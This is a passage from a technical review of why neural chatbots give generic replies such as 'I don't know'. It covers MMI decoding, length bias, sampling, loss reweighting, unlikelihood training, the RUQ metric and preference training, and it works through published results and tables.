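The new term measures how well the reply predicts the message. "I don't know" can follow almost anything, so it predicts no message in particular. To estimate this term, Li and colleagues trained a second network on the same data with messages and replies swapped.

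This reverse form cannot guide the choice of each word, because the second network can only score complete replies, and there are far too many possible replies to score them all. Li and colleagues therefore used ordinary beam search to produce a list of candidates and the reverse form to re-rank it. The candidates are generally grammatical, so the chosen reply usually is too, but a good reply that is missing from the list cannot be chosen. A long list helps, but Jiang and de Rijke point out that a beam of 200 is much slower than basic decoding. A narrower beam may be enough, since BLEU fell only from 5.90 to 5.76 when Li and colleagues cut the beam to 20, which still gave 173 candidates on average.

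### What MMI changed

Neither form of MMI changed the chatbot's training, so any improvement came from choosing differently among the replies it could already produce. The table gives the results on Twitter and film dialogue.

| Data | Decoding | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | Greedy | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Twitter | MMI, penalty form | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
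| Twitter | MMI, reverse form | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Film dialogue | Beam search | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| Film dialogue | MMI, penalty form | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.066 |
| Film dialogue | MMI, reverse form | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

(Li and colleagues also print percentage gains for the film data, not all of which match these figures. The rise in BLEU from 1.28 to 1.44 is 12.5%, for example, not 28.2%.)

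Greedy decoding searches less thoroughly than beam search, so it tends to return less probable replies. On Twitter these were more varied, as the view predicts. Reverse MMI raised distinct-2 to two and a half times the beam-search figure. On film dialogue the penalty form did better, probably because the candidates for re-ranking were all stock phrases. The BLEU gains should be read with some caution, because the Twitter test set favoured interesting human replies, which puts dull answers at a disadvantage.

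The ordinary model had replied "I have no idea what you're talking about" to the Twitter user with biscuits waiting, whereas reverse MMI replied "I'll send you a pic when I get home xx". The penalty form, trained on films, was less reliable. It answered "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world", which has little to do with the message, though it is not a stock phrase.

People preferred the MMI replies, though not by much. Five judges compared the outputs for each of 1,000 Twitter messages and were told to favour specific replies. On a scale where 0 means no preference, reverse MMI led beam search by 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14) and greedy decoding by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11). It led an older system, built on phrase-by-phrase translation, by 0.29, although that system's replies were more varied, with a distinct-2 of 0.351. Seven other judges rated each reverse MMI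 reply for overall quality, giving an average of 3.84 out of 5, but no other system was rated this way.

### Whether MMI rewards relevance or variety

Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, object that MMI treats two faults as one. A chatbot can be varied but uninformative, as when it alternates between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you", or informative but not varied, as when it always answers "I like music" and never "I like jazz".

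The objection fits how MMI decoding works, because the score compares one reply with one message and doesn't depend on the chatbot's other replies. "I like music" is much more likely after messages about music than after other messages, so it can score well every time music comes up. Li and colleagues also tried adding a technique that promotes variety directly. It made the wording more varied but not the meaning, with "I haven't a clue" in place of "I don't know".

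The objection is weaker against mutual information itself. Averaged over a set of conversations, mutual information equals the entropy of the replies minus the entropy that remains once the message is known. A chatbot that gave everyone the same reply would score zero, so a high average requires some variety, as Zhang and colleagues recognise. But MMI decoding scores each reply separately instead of computing this average, using a weight that people adjust by hand or tune to BLEU.

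Zhang and colleagues tried to get both qualities by changing the training. They trained a chatbot against a second network that tried to distinguish the chatbot's replies from people's, which encourages variety, and rewarded replies from which a reverse network could predict the message. They report gains in both on Twitter and Reddit data. They also warn that the reverse network can predict the same generic message from many different replies, which would weaken the re-ranking in MMI as well.

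MMI does not always increase variety, either. *SMRT Chatbots* (2020) reports re-ranking 100 candidates per message with a reverse model. Distinct word pairs as a share of all word pairs fell from 11.6% to 10.1% for an ordinary chatbot, and from 17.4% to 15.7% for one trained on paraphrases of the reference replies. The human replies scored 38.9%. Automatic quality scores also fell. Re-ranking cannot add variety that the candidate lists lack, which may explain the difference from the Twitter results.

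A reply that suits its message can still leave the other speaker with nothing to answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) let an MMI chatbot talk to a copy of itself. One conversation began with "Where are you going?" and "I'm going to the restroom", after which the two copies just kept saying "See you later" to each other. Across 1,000 opening messages, the MMI chatbot's conversations lasted an average of 3.40 turns before one side gave a dull reply or repeated itself, compared with 2.68 for an ordinary chatbot.

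They then used the mutual information score as a reward during training, along with rewards for saying something new and for replies unlikely to draw a dull answer. This raised the average conversation to 4.48 turns, but the test ended a conversation when a chatbot used a dull phrase, and the training had penalised much the same kind of phrase. Judges who read whole conversations preferred the new chatbot in 72% of comparisons and the MMI chatbot in 12%. For single replies, the new chatbot led by only 40% to 36%. When two copies of the new chatbot talked to each other, they also fell into longer loops, repeatedly asking each other's name and age.

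### Why the most probable reply is often short

MMI was not designed to make replies long, and many of its best examples are very short. Its top three answers to "What is your name?" were "Blue!", "Peter." and "Tyler." Short replies need a separate explanation, which is partly arithmetic.

Each added word multiplies a reply's probability by a number below one. A three-word reply whose words each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of 0.125, while a ten-word reply whose words each have a probability of 0.8 has a total of 0.107. Picking the most probable reply therefore selects the short one, even though the model gave each word in the long one a much higher probability.

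Length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of words, reverses this ranking. But the scores in the "What is your name?" example were already averaged per word, and "I don't know" still came first. A preference for short replies therefore cannot fully explain generic ones.

The clearest evidence of this preference comes from translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a search guaranteed to find a model's most probable output. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German model.

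For 51.8% of the sentences, the model gave the highest probability to an empty translation, in which it generates the end marker immediately. Ordinary beam search with ten partial translations never returned an empty one, but only because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Its translations were about as long as the human ones and scored 30.3 on BLEU, while exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 and produced output only 6% as long as the human translations. Empty translations were more common for longer sentences, and were the most probable output for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

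*Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) gives a milder example, closer to a vague reply. For "Her husband is a former Tory councillor", the model gave a higher probability to a German sentence without "Tory" than to a complete translation. Greedy decoding kept the detail because the next word was, at that point, more probable than a full stop. A wide beam search kept both versions and returned the one without "Tory".

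### The budget argument

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, explain why a model that writes word by word has trouble getting the length right. At every step, it gives some probability to the end marker. A longer output can score higher than stopping there only if the combined probability of all its remaining words is greater than the probability of stopping. The model therefore has to set the probability of stopping correctly before it has computed the probabilities of the words that would follow.

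In one of their examples, a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, the empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1, or about 1 in 24,000 if the logarithm is natural. That is a low probability, but the correct translation had already fallen below it by its third token.

A narrow search hides the mistake. The end marker ranked only 622nd among the possible first tokens, so any beam narrower than that discarded the empty translation at the first step. When the beam was widened from 10 to 1,000, a Russian–English model's translations shrank from 90% of the reference length to 31%, and the wider beam returned empty output for 37.3% of sentences.

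Murray and Chiang trace this to a known weakness called label bias. If a model gives an opening too much probability, it can't correct the error later, because the probabilities of everything that can follow must still add up to one. The end marker is the extreme case, because only one thing can follow it. Eikema and Aziz dispute the name, since label bias in the strict sense arises when a model receives its input bit by bit, and a translation model receives the whole sentence at the start. They also found that empty translations are rare. For most test sentences, none appeared in 1,000 random samples, and for the others, they appeared about once.

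Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation falls as the source sentence gets longer, so the model learns that long sentences need long translations. But the probability of any one full translation falls faster, because a longer sentence can be translated in more ways. The researchers repeated the exact search on three language models with 7 billion parameters each, small by current standards, using 1,000 written instructions. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, which are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. LLaMA mostly gave a non-empty answer when a factual question had a single right answer. Alpaca and Guanaco gave empty answers mostly to open-ended requests.

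### Making replies longer

The simplest correction adds a fixed reward for every word. Murray and Chiang tuned the reward on about 1,000 sentences, raising it when the translations came out too short and lowering it when they came out too long. For the Russian–English model, this brought output to 98% of the reference length with a beam of ten. With a beam of 1,000, it kept BLEU at 25.7, while the uncorrected model scored 3.7. The best reward differed for every language pair and beam width, so it must be retuned for each system. Correcting length also doesn't fully solve the problem. Stahlberg and Byrne found that exact search with length normalisation produced translations of about the right length, but they scored slightly lower than those from ordinary beam search (36.4 against 37.0).

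Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, applied a blunter rule to chatbots, blocking the end marker until the reply reached a minimum number of tokens. They had a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot hold conversations with itself, with and without the rule, and asked crowdworkers which version they would rather talk to for a long time. A minimum of 5 tokens made no real difference (52% against 48%). Crowdworkers preferred the version with a minimum of 10 tokens in 68% of comparisons, 20 tokens in 83%, and 40 tokens in 82%.

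The result held when people talked to the chatbot. Without the rule, its conversations tied with those of Google's Meena, and with a minimum of 20 tokens per reply they won 75% of comparisons. Against conversations between two people, the chatbot's conversations won 21% of comparisons without the rule and 49% with it.

The rule forced longer replies whether or not the conversation called for them. Average length rose from 9.5 to 21.3 tokens, barely above the minimum of 20, so the model usually stopped almost as soon as the rule allowed. People talking to each other averaged 18.0 tokens. A chatbot under this rule cannot answer a simple question with a single word, and Roller and colleagues note that overlong replies make a bot seem to waffle and not listen. They also tried predicting a suitable minimum for each turn from human conversations. This won 81% of comparisons, about the same as the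 fixed minimum, but made the system more complicated.

The rule made replies longer and more engaging, but the chatbot still overused stock phrases. In 100 conversations with crowdworkers, it used "do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same amount of human conversation. It used "lot of fun" 39 times and "have any hobbies" 34 times, and people used neither. Roller and colleagues suspect their evaluation missed this because each conversation lasted only about 14 turns, too few for anyone to get bored.

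### Sampling and what it costs

Sampling is the most direct application of this view, since it returns each reply as often as the model predicts people would give it, but its small errors add up. Yoshida and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story contains ten misspellings on average and has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of containing none. The most probable story has no misspellings, because the correct spelling is more likely at every word.

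Real samples show the same loss of quality. Eikema and Aziz scored translations with METEOR, which measures overlap with a human translation. On text from outside the training data, beam search averaged 28.6 across six language pairs, while single random samples averaged 22.4. Roller and colleagues describe the same trade-off in chatbots, where less probable replies are less dull but more likely to make no sense.

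Most systems that sample therefore limit how random the sampling is. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Lowering the temperature, a setting that adjusts the probabilities before each draw, makes probable tokens more probable. These methods prevent many errors, but they also move the output back towards the most probable reply. If the nine different replies in the opening example were single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 would square their probabilities and rescale them, and "I don't know" would come up one time in three instead of one in five.

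Meena used a method called sample-and-rank, which draws several replies at random and returns the most probable one. In the opening example, a set of 20 draws would include "I don't know" 99% of the time, and the method would then return it. If the phrase had a probability of 2%, it would still appear in about a third of the sets, and the method would return it whenever every other reply in the set was less probable. Sample-and-rank works better when the stock phrase is rare enough to be missing from most sets.

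Roller and colleagues compared these methods directly, requiring beam search to produce at least 20 tokens. Top-k sampling tied with beam search at 50% each, and sample-and-rank won 52% of comparisons, a difference well within chance. If the most probable reply were always a poor choice, sampling should have won clearly. Yoshida and colleagues found something similar when they searched for the most probable output of an exact length. In translation and story writing, where they could test lengths of up to 12 tokens, the most probable outputs were nearly always fluent once they were long enough. Much of the harm of picking the most probable output seems to come from letting it be too short.

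Eikema and Aziz suggest a middle way that translation researchers used before neural networks. The method draws a set of samples, 30 in their test, and returns the one that most resembles the rest. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so it is rarely chosen. On text from outside the training data, the average METEOR score was 28.8, level with beam search. The method did worse than beam search for German and better for Nepali and Sinhala, which have little training data.

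This method may work less well for conversation than for translation. Good translations of a sentence share most of their words, but the eight specific replies in the opening example might share none. The method would then pick "I don't know", because it is the reply most likely to appear twice in the set. Eikema and Aziz point out that the method reduces to picking the most probable output when only exact matches count as similar.

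Sampling also reproduces any errors in the model's probabilities. A perfect model would produce "I don't know" two times in ten. Some experiments suggest that chatbots give the phrase too high a probability, in which case sampling will produce it too often.

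## The view that models are badly fitted to common words and stock phrases

A third view is that chatbots give generic replies because training makes them assign common words and stock phrases a higher probability than people's use of them justifies. Careful decoding could hide this error but not remove it, so it should be fixed in training.

Jiang and de Rijke proposed an early version of this view, which they called over-confidence. They plotted the probabilities their model assigned to words as it wrote one reply, and saw the top choice grow more probable from word to word until the model started to repeat itself. They suggested label smoothing and a training penalty for putting nearly all the probability on a few words, but tested neither.

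### Weighting the loss by word frequency

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, looked for the cause of generic replies in the loss, the sum that training minimises. If every occurrence of a word adds about the same amount to this sum, a word that occurs 10,000 times adds a thousand times as much as one that occurs ten times, so training mostly reduces the loss from common words.

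The main evidence was how replies began. "I" opened 14% of the replies in the training data, but 74% of the model's replies to one set of messages and 72% to another. The model also overused some later words, such as "not", which made up about 1% of the training words and 5% of the model's. The opening word matters most because it limits what can follow, and "I" leads easily to "I'm" or "I don't know".

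Jiang and colleagues therefore multiplied each word's loss by a weight that falls as the word becomes more common:

weight(word) = 1 − f(word) / f(most frequent word)

Here f is the word's share of the model's own replies. In those replies, the most frequent token made up 11% of the text and "I" made up 10%, so "I" gets a weight of about 0.09. "Not", at 5%, gets 0.55, and a word that makes up one in a thousand gets 0.99. The most frequent token gets zero, so the model learns nothing more from it. (Jiang and colleagues then rescale the weights to average 1, which changes little because nearly all of the 25,000 words already have weights close to 1.)

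A variant penalises the model only when it plays safe. If the model's choice at some position is a more common word than the one the person used, the loss there goes up:

weight = 1 + max(0, n(model's word) − n(person's word)) / N

In this formula, n is a word's count and N is the total count of all words. If the person used a very rare word and the model instead picks one that makes up 10% of the text, the loss rises by only about a tenth.

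For both methods, Jiang and colleagues first trained a chatbot in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it with the weights, because using them from the start gave no consistent gain. The table shows distinct-2 for film subtitles and Twitter. The row for the variant uses word counts from people's replies, which worked better on film subtitles than counts from the model's replies.

| Method | Films | Twitter |
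|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.086 | 0.177 |
| Ordinary training, then ordinary fine-tuning | 0.142 | 0.175 |
| Penalty for playing safe | 0.197 | 0.178 |
| Frequency weights | 0.205 | 0.242 |
| MMI, penalty form | 0.107 | 0.182 |
| MMI, reverse form | 0.122 | 0.152 |

Nearly half of the gain on film subtitles came from fine-tuning in smaller batches, without weights. On Twitter, all of the gain came from the weights. Jiang and colleagues also used distinct-1 to decide when to stop training, which favours models that score well on variety.

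Three judges compared the two chatbots' replies to each of 1,000 Twitter messages. They preferred the frequency-weighted chatbot in 38.6% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 21.5%.

The gains were smaller when other researchers repeated the test. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Diversifying Dialog Generation via Adaptive Label Smoothing*, trained a newer kind of network with each method. Frequency weights raised distinct-2 from 0.094 to 0.110 on DailyDialog and from 0.099 to 0.141 on film subtitles, while human replies scored 0.377 and 0.432. The two remedies Jiang and de Rijke suggested did about as well. Penalizing confident predictions raised the scores to 0.129 on DailyDialog and 0.127 on film subtitles. Label smoothing raised the film subtitle score to 0.131 but lowered the DailyDialog score to 0.088.

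### Does "I" open too many replies?

The jump from 14% to 72% does not show that the model had learned the wrong probabilities, because Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding. If "I" is the most common opening word, a perfectly fitted model will give it the highest probability after many messages, and greedy decoding will pick it each time. A model that ignored the message would open every reply with "I", even if it gave "I" a probability of exactly 14%.

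The argument from the loss has a similar gap. Common words add more to the sum because people use them more, and this is how a model learns how often people use them. The ordinary loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human ones, whereas the weighted loss is lowest when each probability is proportional to the human one multiplied by the weight. Suppose people open with "I" 14% of the time after some message. If "I" has a weight of 0.09, a fully trained model would give it a probability of about 1.5%. That matches human usage less closely than the ordinary loss would, though it could still make greedy replies sound more human. The weights work much like the penalty in MMI, which also lowers the score of whatever is common in general, but they apply during training.

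If a model has learned the right probabilities, random samples from it should contain common words as often as human text does. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) tests this on the conversations used in the ConvAI2 competition. It sorts the vocabulary into four groups by how often people use each word. The most common words make up 40% of what people write, and the other groups make up 30%, 20% and 10%. Under ordinary decoding, which favours the most probable words, the most common group made up 49.1% of the chatbot's words. Under unrestricted sampling from the same chatbot, it made up 39.4% and the other groups made up 30.2%, 20.1% and 10.1%, so decoding caused essentially all of the overuse.

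Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) had already found the same in translation, in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*. Sampled translations matched human word frequencies except for extremely rare words, while beam search overused common words. In a more controlled experiment, they replaced each occurrence of ten chosen words in the training data with one of two made-up alternatives, at a rate they set. Samples from a model trained on this data reproduced the rate closely, but beam search overused the more frequent alternative.

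Both tests concern single words. A chatbot could use every word as often as people do and still give "I don't know" too high a probability as a complete reply to a particular message. Ott and colleagues did find a misfit in whole sentences, but their translation model was under-confident, spreading its probability over too many different sentences. Two human translations of the same English sentence into French overlapped with a BLEU score of 44.5, while two random translations from the model scored only 28.6. Spreading probability too widely could still favour stock phrases. Ott and colleagues suspect that it takes probability away from good translations and so makes one particular error, copying the source sentence, more prominent by comparison. "I don't know" could become relatively more likely in the same way if specific replies lose probability to slight variations of themselves.

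### Unlikelihood training

Another repair teaches the model what not to write. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that maximum-likelihood training is itself a main cause of dull and repetitive text. They added a second term to the loss at each step:

loss = −log p(correct word) − α × Σ log(1 − p(unwanted word))

The sum is over unwanted words, here those that have already appeared in the text, and α sets the weight of the sum. An unwanted word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. A further stage of training penalised repeated phrases in the model's own output.

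The tests used Wikipedia articles, not conversation. With greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in the ordinary model's text were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Both penalties together cut the repeats to 5.8%. When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the new one's text 82% of the time.

Li and Roller's group adapted the idea to chatbots by penalising each word according to how much the chatbot overused it compared with people. The table compares the results with the sampling test. F1 again measures overlap with the reference reply, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

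| Chatbot | Most common words (%) | Rarest words (%) | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| Ordinary | 49.1 | 6.8 | 0.199 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary, unrestricted sampling | 39.4 | 10.1 | 0.141 | 11.4 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 10 | 45.9 | 5.8 | 0.201 | 11.9 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 100 | 43.0 | 7.1 | 0.190 | 12.5 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1,000 | 39.9 | 7.3 | 0.174 | 14.4 |

The strongest penalty brought the use of common words down to the human level and lowered F1 less than sampling did (to 0.174, against 0.141). But perplexity rose with every increase in the penalty's strength, which means the model got worse at predicting what people say. Correcting badly fitted probabilities should have made it better. The penalty seems to have distorted a good fit in a way that suits ordinary decoding. Even so, in longer conversations, people preferred the chatbots with α at 10 and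 100 to the ordinary one. They showed no significant preference for the one with α at 1,000, although its use of common words was closest to the human level.

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, penalised whole replies. They counted the chatbot's replies during training and lowered the probability of any reply whose share passed a threshold, such as 1%. On the Switchboard telephone conversations, the most common reply's share of the chatbot's output fell from 37.4% to 9.8%, close to the 10.0% for people. Judges preferred the new replies in 36.4% of comparisons and the old ones in 18.3%. These chatbots also used greedy decoding, so the original 37.4% does not prove that the model was badly fitted either.

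He and Glass's method unexpectedly made the chatbot write long, ungrammatical replies. Every penalised reply ends with the end-of-sentence token, so the training also lowered the probability of stopping. When they stopped penalising the token, replies became extremely short. They settled on a tenth of the full penalty for that token.

Penalising unwanted words can also make other words more likely, because the probabilities of all words must add up to one. Welleck and colleagues showed that, with α at 1, a training step raises the probability of every other word whenever the unwanted word's probability is above 0.5. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the word-by-word penalty because the words that gain may have nothing to do with the text, and because the penalty may not lower the probability of every unwanted word when there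 are several.

Retests of these methods have given conflicting results. Wang and colleagues found that unlikelihood training raised distinct-2 on DailyDialog from 0.094 to 0.130 and also raised BLEU. *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation* reports that on the same dataset, unlikelihood and negative training left distinct-2 almost unchanged and cut the strictest BLEU score by more than half. Judges in that study rated replies from the two older methods much less fluent than those from a new method, which tied with the ordinary chatbot on fluency in 76% of comparisons.

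The new method trains a deliberately dull chatbot on the half of the data whose replies followed the widest range of messages, then trains the real chatbot to differ from the dull one on each message. It does not rely on frequency to decide what to penalise. Judges found the real chatbot's replies more informative than the ordinary chatbot's in 77.3% of comparisons and less informative in 4.0%, and BLEU barely changed. This is among the better results for fixing dull replies during training, though it does not show that the ordinary chatbot's probabilities were wrong.

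### Relative Utterance Quantity

Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, tested whole replies without any decoding. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as a conversation needs. For each message, they computed the model's average log-probability per token for the reference reply and for "I don't know." Relative Utterance Quantity (RUQ) is the percentage of messages for which the reference scores higher. The film-subtitle chatbot that ranked "I don't know." above "My name is Robert." would fail on that message if the latter were the reference reply.

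Khayrallah and Sedoc computed RUQ mainly on the training data. The model has already seen those replies, so it should score them above a stock phrase. If it does not, they argue, the problem lies in the data or the model and needs fixing before decoding.

They trained chatbots on about 80,000 turns from DailyDialog, starting from settings that other researchers had chosen for translation with little training data. They then tried many combinations of five settings: 

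- the size of the vocabulary
- the learning rate, which is how far each training step moves the network
- label smoothing
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorising
- a separate dropout rate for certain inner parts of the network

They picked the combination with the best METEOR score against several human replies per message. They also repeated everything on data cleaned with the entropy filter of Csaky and colleagues, using the version Csaky's group had found most effective. Crowdworkers rated replies to 100 messages on a scale of 1 to 5.

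| Chatbot | RUQ, training (%) | RUQ, test (%) | Distinct-2 | Coherence | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered data, starting settings | 28.5 | 12.2 | 0.103 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Unfiltered data, tuned | 95.3 | 35.7 | 0.180 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Filtered data, starting settings | 37.9 | 15.5 | 0.107 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Filtered data, tuned | 89.2 | 30.7 | 0.183 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| People | – | – | – | 4.6 | 4.0 |

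With the starting settings, the chatbot scored "I don't know." above the correct reply for 71.5% of the messages it had trained on. Tuning the training settings, with the same data and network design, cut this to 4.7%. Filtering alone helped much less, and the filtered chatbot still scored the stock phrase higher most of the time. These results count against the idea that ambiguous training pairs are the main cause.

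The ten best systems in the search all had small vocabularies of 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 subword pieces, which are fragments that can be combined into rarer words. Khayrallah and Sedoc recommend 4,000 to 8,000. They suggest that their smaller vocabularies may be why filtering helped them less than it had helped Csaky and colleagues, who used about 16,000 whole words. Vocabulary size cannot explain the jump in RUQ, because the untuned and tuned chatbots both used 4,000 pieces. Tuning kept the learning rate the same but lowered dropout from 0.4 to zero, lowered the inner dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.1, and raised label smoothing from 0.2 to 0.4.

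### How much of the gain was memorising

Turning off dropout makes it easier for a network to memorise its training data, and memorisation improves RUQ on training messages. On test messages, the tuned chatbot still preferred "I don't know." 64.3% of the time.

Even the test figure may be too high. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, found that 23% of the test pairs in DailyDialog are exact copies of training pairs, probably because the English-learning websites behind the dataset share materials. A chatbot they trained answered "Nice to see you, Patrick" with "Bob! I hear your team won the match", which matches the reference word for word and could only have come from memory. If the release that Khayrallah and Sedoc used has the same overlap, and the tuned chatbot got every copied pair right, its RUQ on the remaining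 messages would be about 16%. That is a rough worst case, but it is not far above the untuned chatbot's 12.2%. Khayrallah and Sedoc also chose the best settings by METEOR score, which would have favoured memorising.

Copied pairs in DailyDialog affect other results too. Wang and colleagues' own method, which stops raising a word's probability once the model is confident of it, reached a distinct-2 of 0.235 on this dataset, two and a half times the ordinary model's. On a version without the copies, Wen and colleagues measured 0.270 for this method and 0.254 for an ordinary model of the same type. They trained the two models with different software, so the comparison is not exact.

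A low RUQ on new messages also does not prove a bad fit. Suppose people answer a message with "I don't know." once in 200 times, and a ten-token reference reply has a true probability of one in a million because there are so many other things to say. If the stock phrase is five tokens long, a perfect model would score it at −1.06 per token and the reference at −1.38, so the reference scores lower even though both probabilities are correct. Only the training-data figure tests whether the model has learned its own examples, and a model can pass that test by memorising them.

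Tuning made the chatbot's replies more varied but barely more interesting to raters. Distinct-2 rose from 0.103 to 0.180, while interest rose only from 2.6 to 2.7, compared with 4.0 for people. When crowdworkers compared the two chatbots directly on 480 messages, they preferred the untuned one 36.3% of the time and the tuned one 36.5%. Khayrallah and Sedoc did not report how often each chatbot replied "I don't know". RUQ also makes comparisons only with that phrase, so a chatbot with a high RUQ may still answer with something equally bland.

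## Preference training: longer replies that still resemble each other

The chatbots of 2015 to 2021 gave short replies that resembled each other, while large language models give longer replies that are still alike. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) prints six answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to a request for one well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. All six name *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and four praise its themes of racial injustice and empathy in nearly the same words. None is especially short, and none would fit a different message, so they are not generic in the way the older chatbots' replies were. But six people asked the same question would probably name more than one book.

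### Longer replies with more varied words

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with actors who play patients in medical training. It used 21 transcripts of interviews about respiratory complaints, with 1,095 pairs of turns. Given the patient's details, each model answered the doctor's original questions one at a time in the patient's place, so every model reply has a matching reply from an actor.

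Most of the models wrote longer turns than the actors, who averaged 12.9 words. GPT-4o averaged 11.8 words and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.2, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 41.3, and Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, 89.7.

All ten models also used more varied words than the actors, by measures meant to allow for length, but length probably still explains part of the difference. One of the measures divides the number of different words by the square root of twice the total number of words. A 13-word turn with no repeats scores 2.55 on it, lower than the 3.58 for a 40-word turn with only 32 different words. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Mixtral, which wrote very long turns, had the most varied vocabulary. But GPT-4o wrote shorter turns than the actors and still scored above them, so length cannot explain the whole difference. The actors also used more interjections and fillers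 (1.12 per turn, against 0.48 to 0.96 for the models), and people constantly reuse the same few.

The models' replies were closer in meaning to the doctor's last question than the actors' replies were. On one of the two similarity scales, the actors scored 0.597 and the models between 0.665 and 0.730. A chatbot that kept answering "I don't know" should score low on this measure, but a reply that repeats part of the question would score high. The result therefore shows that the models' answers were tied to the question, not that they were better.

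Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, found the same for essays. They gave 240 people and four versions of ChatGPT the same English test question, whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation, and collected 30 essays from each version. To keep length from affecting the comparison, they averaged the number of different words in every stretch of 50 words. The table gives this average with its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies between essays in a group. For the people, it shows the range across eight groups, divided by education and first language.

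| Writer | Words per essay | Different words per 50 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 266–287 | 38.3–38.7 | 1.6–2.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 468 | 41.3 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 543 | 41.5 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 350 | 44.2 | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT-o4 mini | 501 | 45.0 | 0.6 |

The two newest versions had the most varied wording, and ChatGPT-4.5 also wrote the shortest essays of the four. The last column shows that ChatGPT's essays were much like one another in how varied their words were, while people's essays differed two to three times as much. Kendro and colleagues measured variety within each essay but did not compare what the essays argued, so their study can't show whether the content was similar. They also paid participants a flat fee, which may have encouraged some to write quickly.

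### From text predictor to assistant

The older chatbots learned only by imitating replies in recorded conversations. Developers build a current assistant in stages:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, by maximum-likelihood training. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of training continues on example requests paired with good answers. People wrote some of these answers, and other language models wrote many of them.
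3. In preference training, judges compare different answers to the same request, and the model learns to write answers more like the ones they prefer. The judges may be people or other models.

Many developers add reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) on tasks whose answers a program can check. The stages after pretraining are called post-training.

Preference training has two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict the judges' verdicts as a score, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

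The later training stages help explain why replies got longer. Film subtitles and tweets are short, while the example answers for assistants are often several paragraphs long. The judges used in preference training may also contribute. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), two families of small models judged pairs of short stories, and post-training made them more sensitive to a story's length. Training a model on such verdicts would push it towards longer answers.

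### How the optimisation concentrates probability

Training on a reward model usually aims to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily it counts. Without this term, the model would be free to put all its probability on the one answer with the highest score. With it, the ideal result has a simple form:

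new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose two answers are equally probable before training and 55% of judges prefer answer A. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of such choices, converts this into a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 1, the trained model gives answer A 55% of the time, which matches the judges. With β at 0.1, it gives answer A 88% of the time. With β at 0.05, it gives answer A 98% of the time, even though 45% of judges preferred the other answer.

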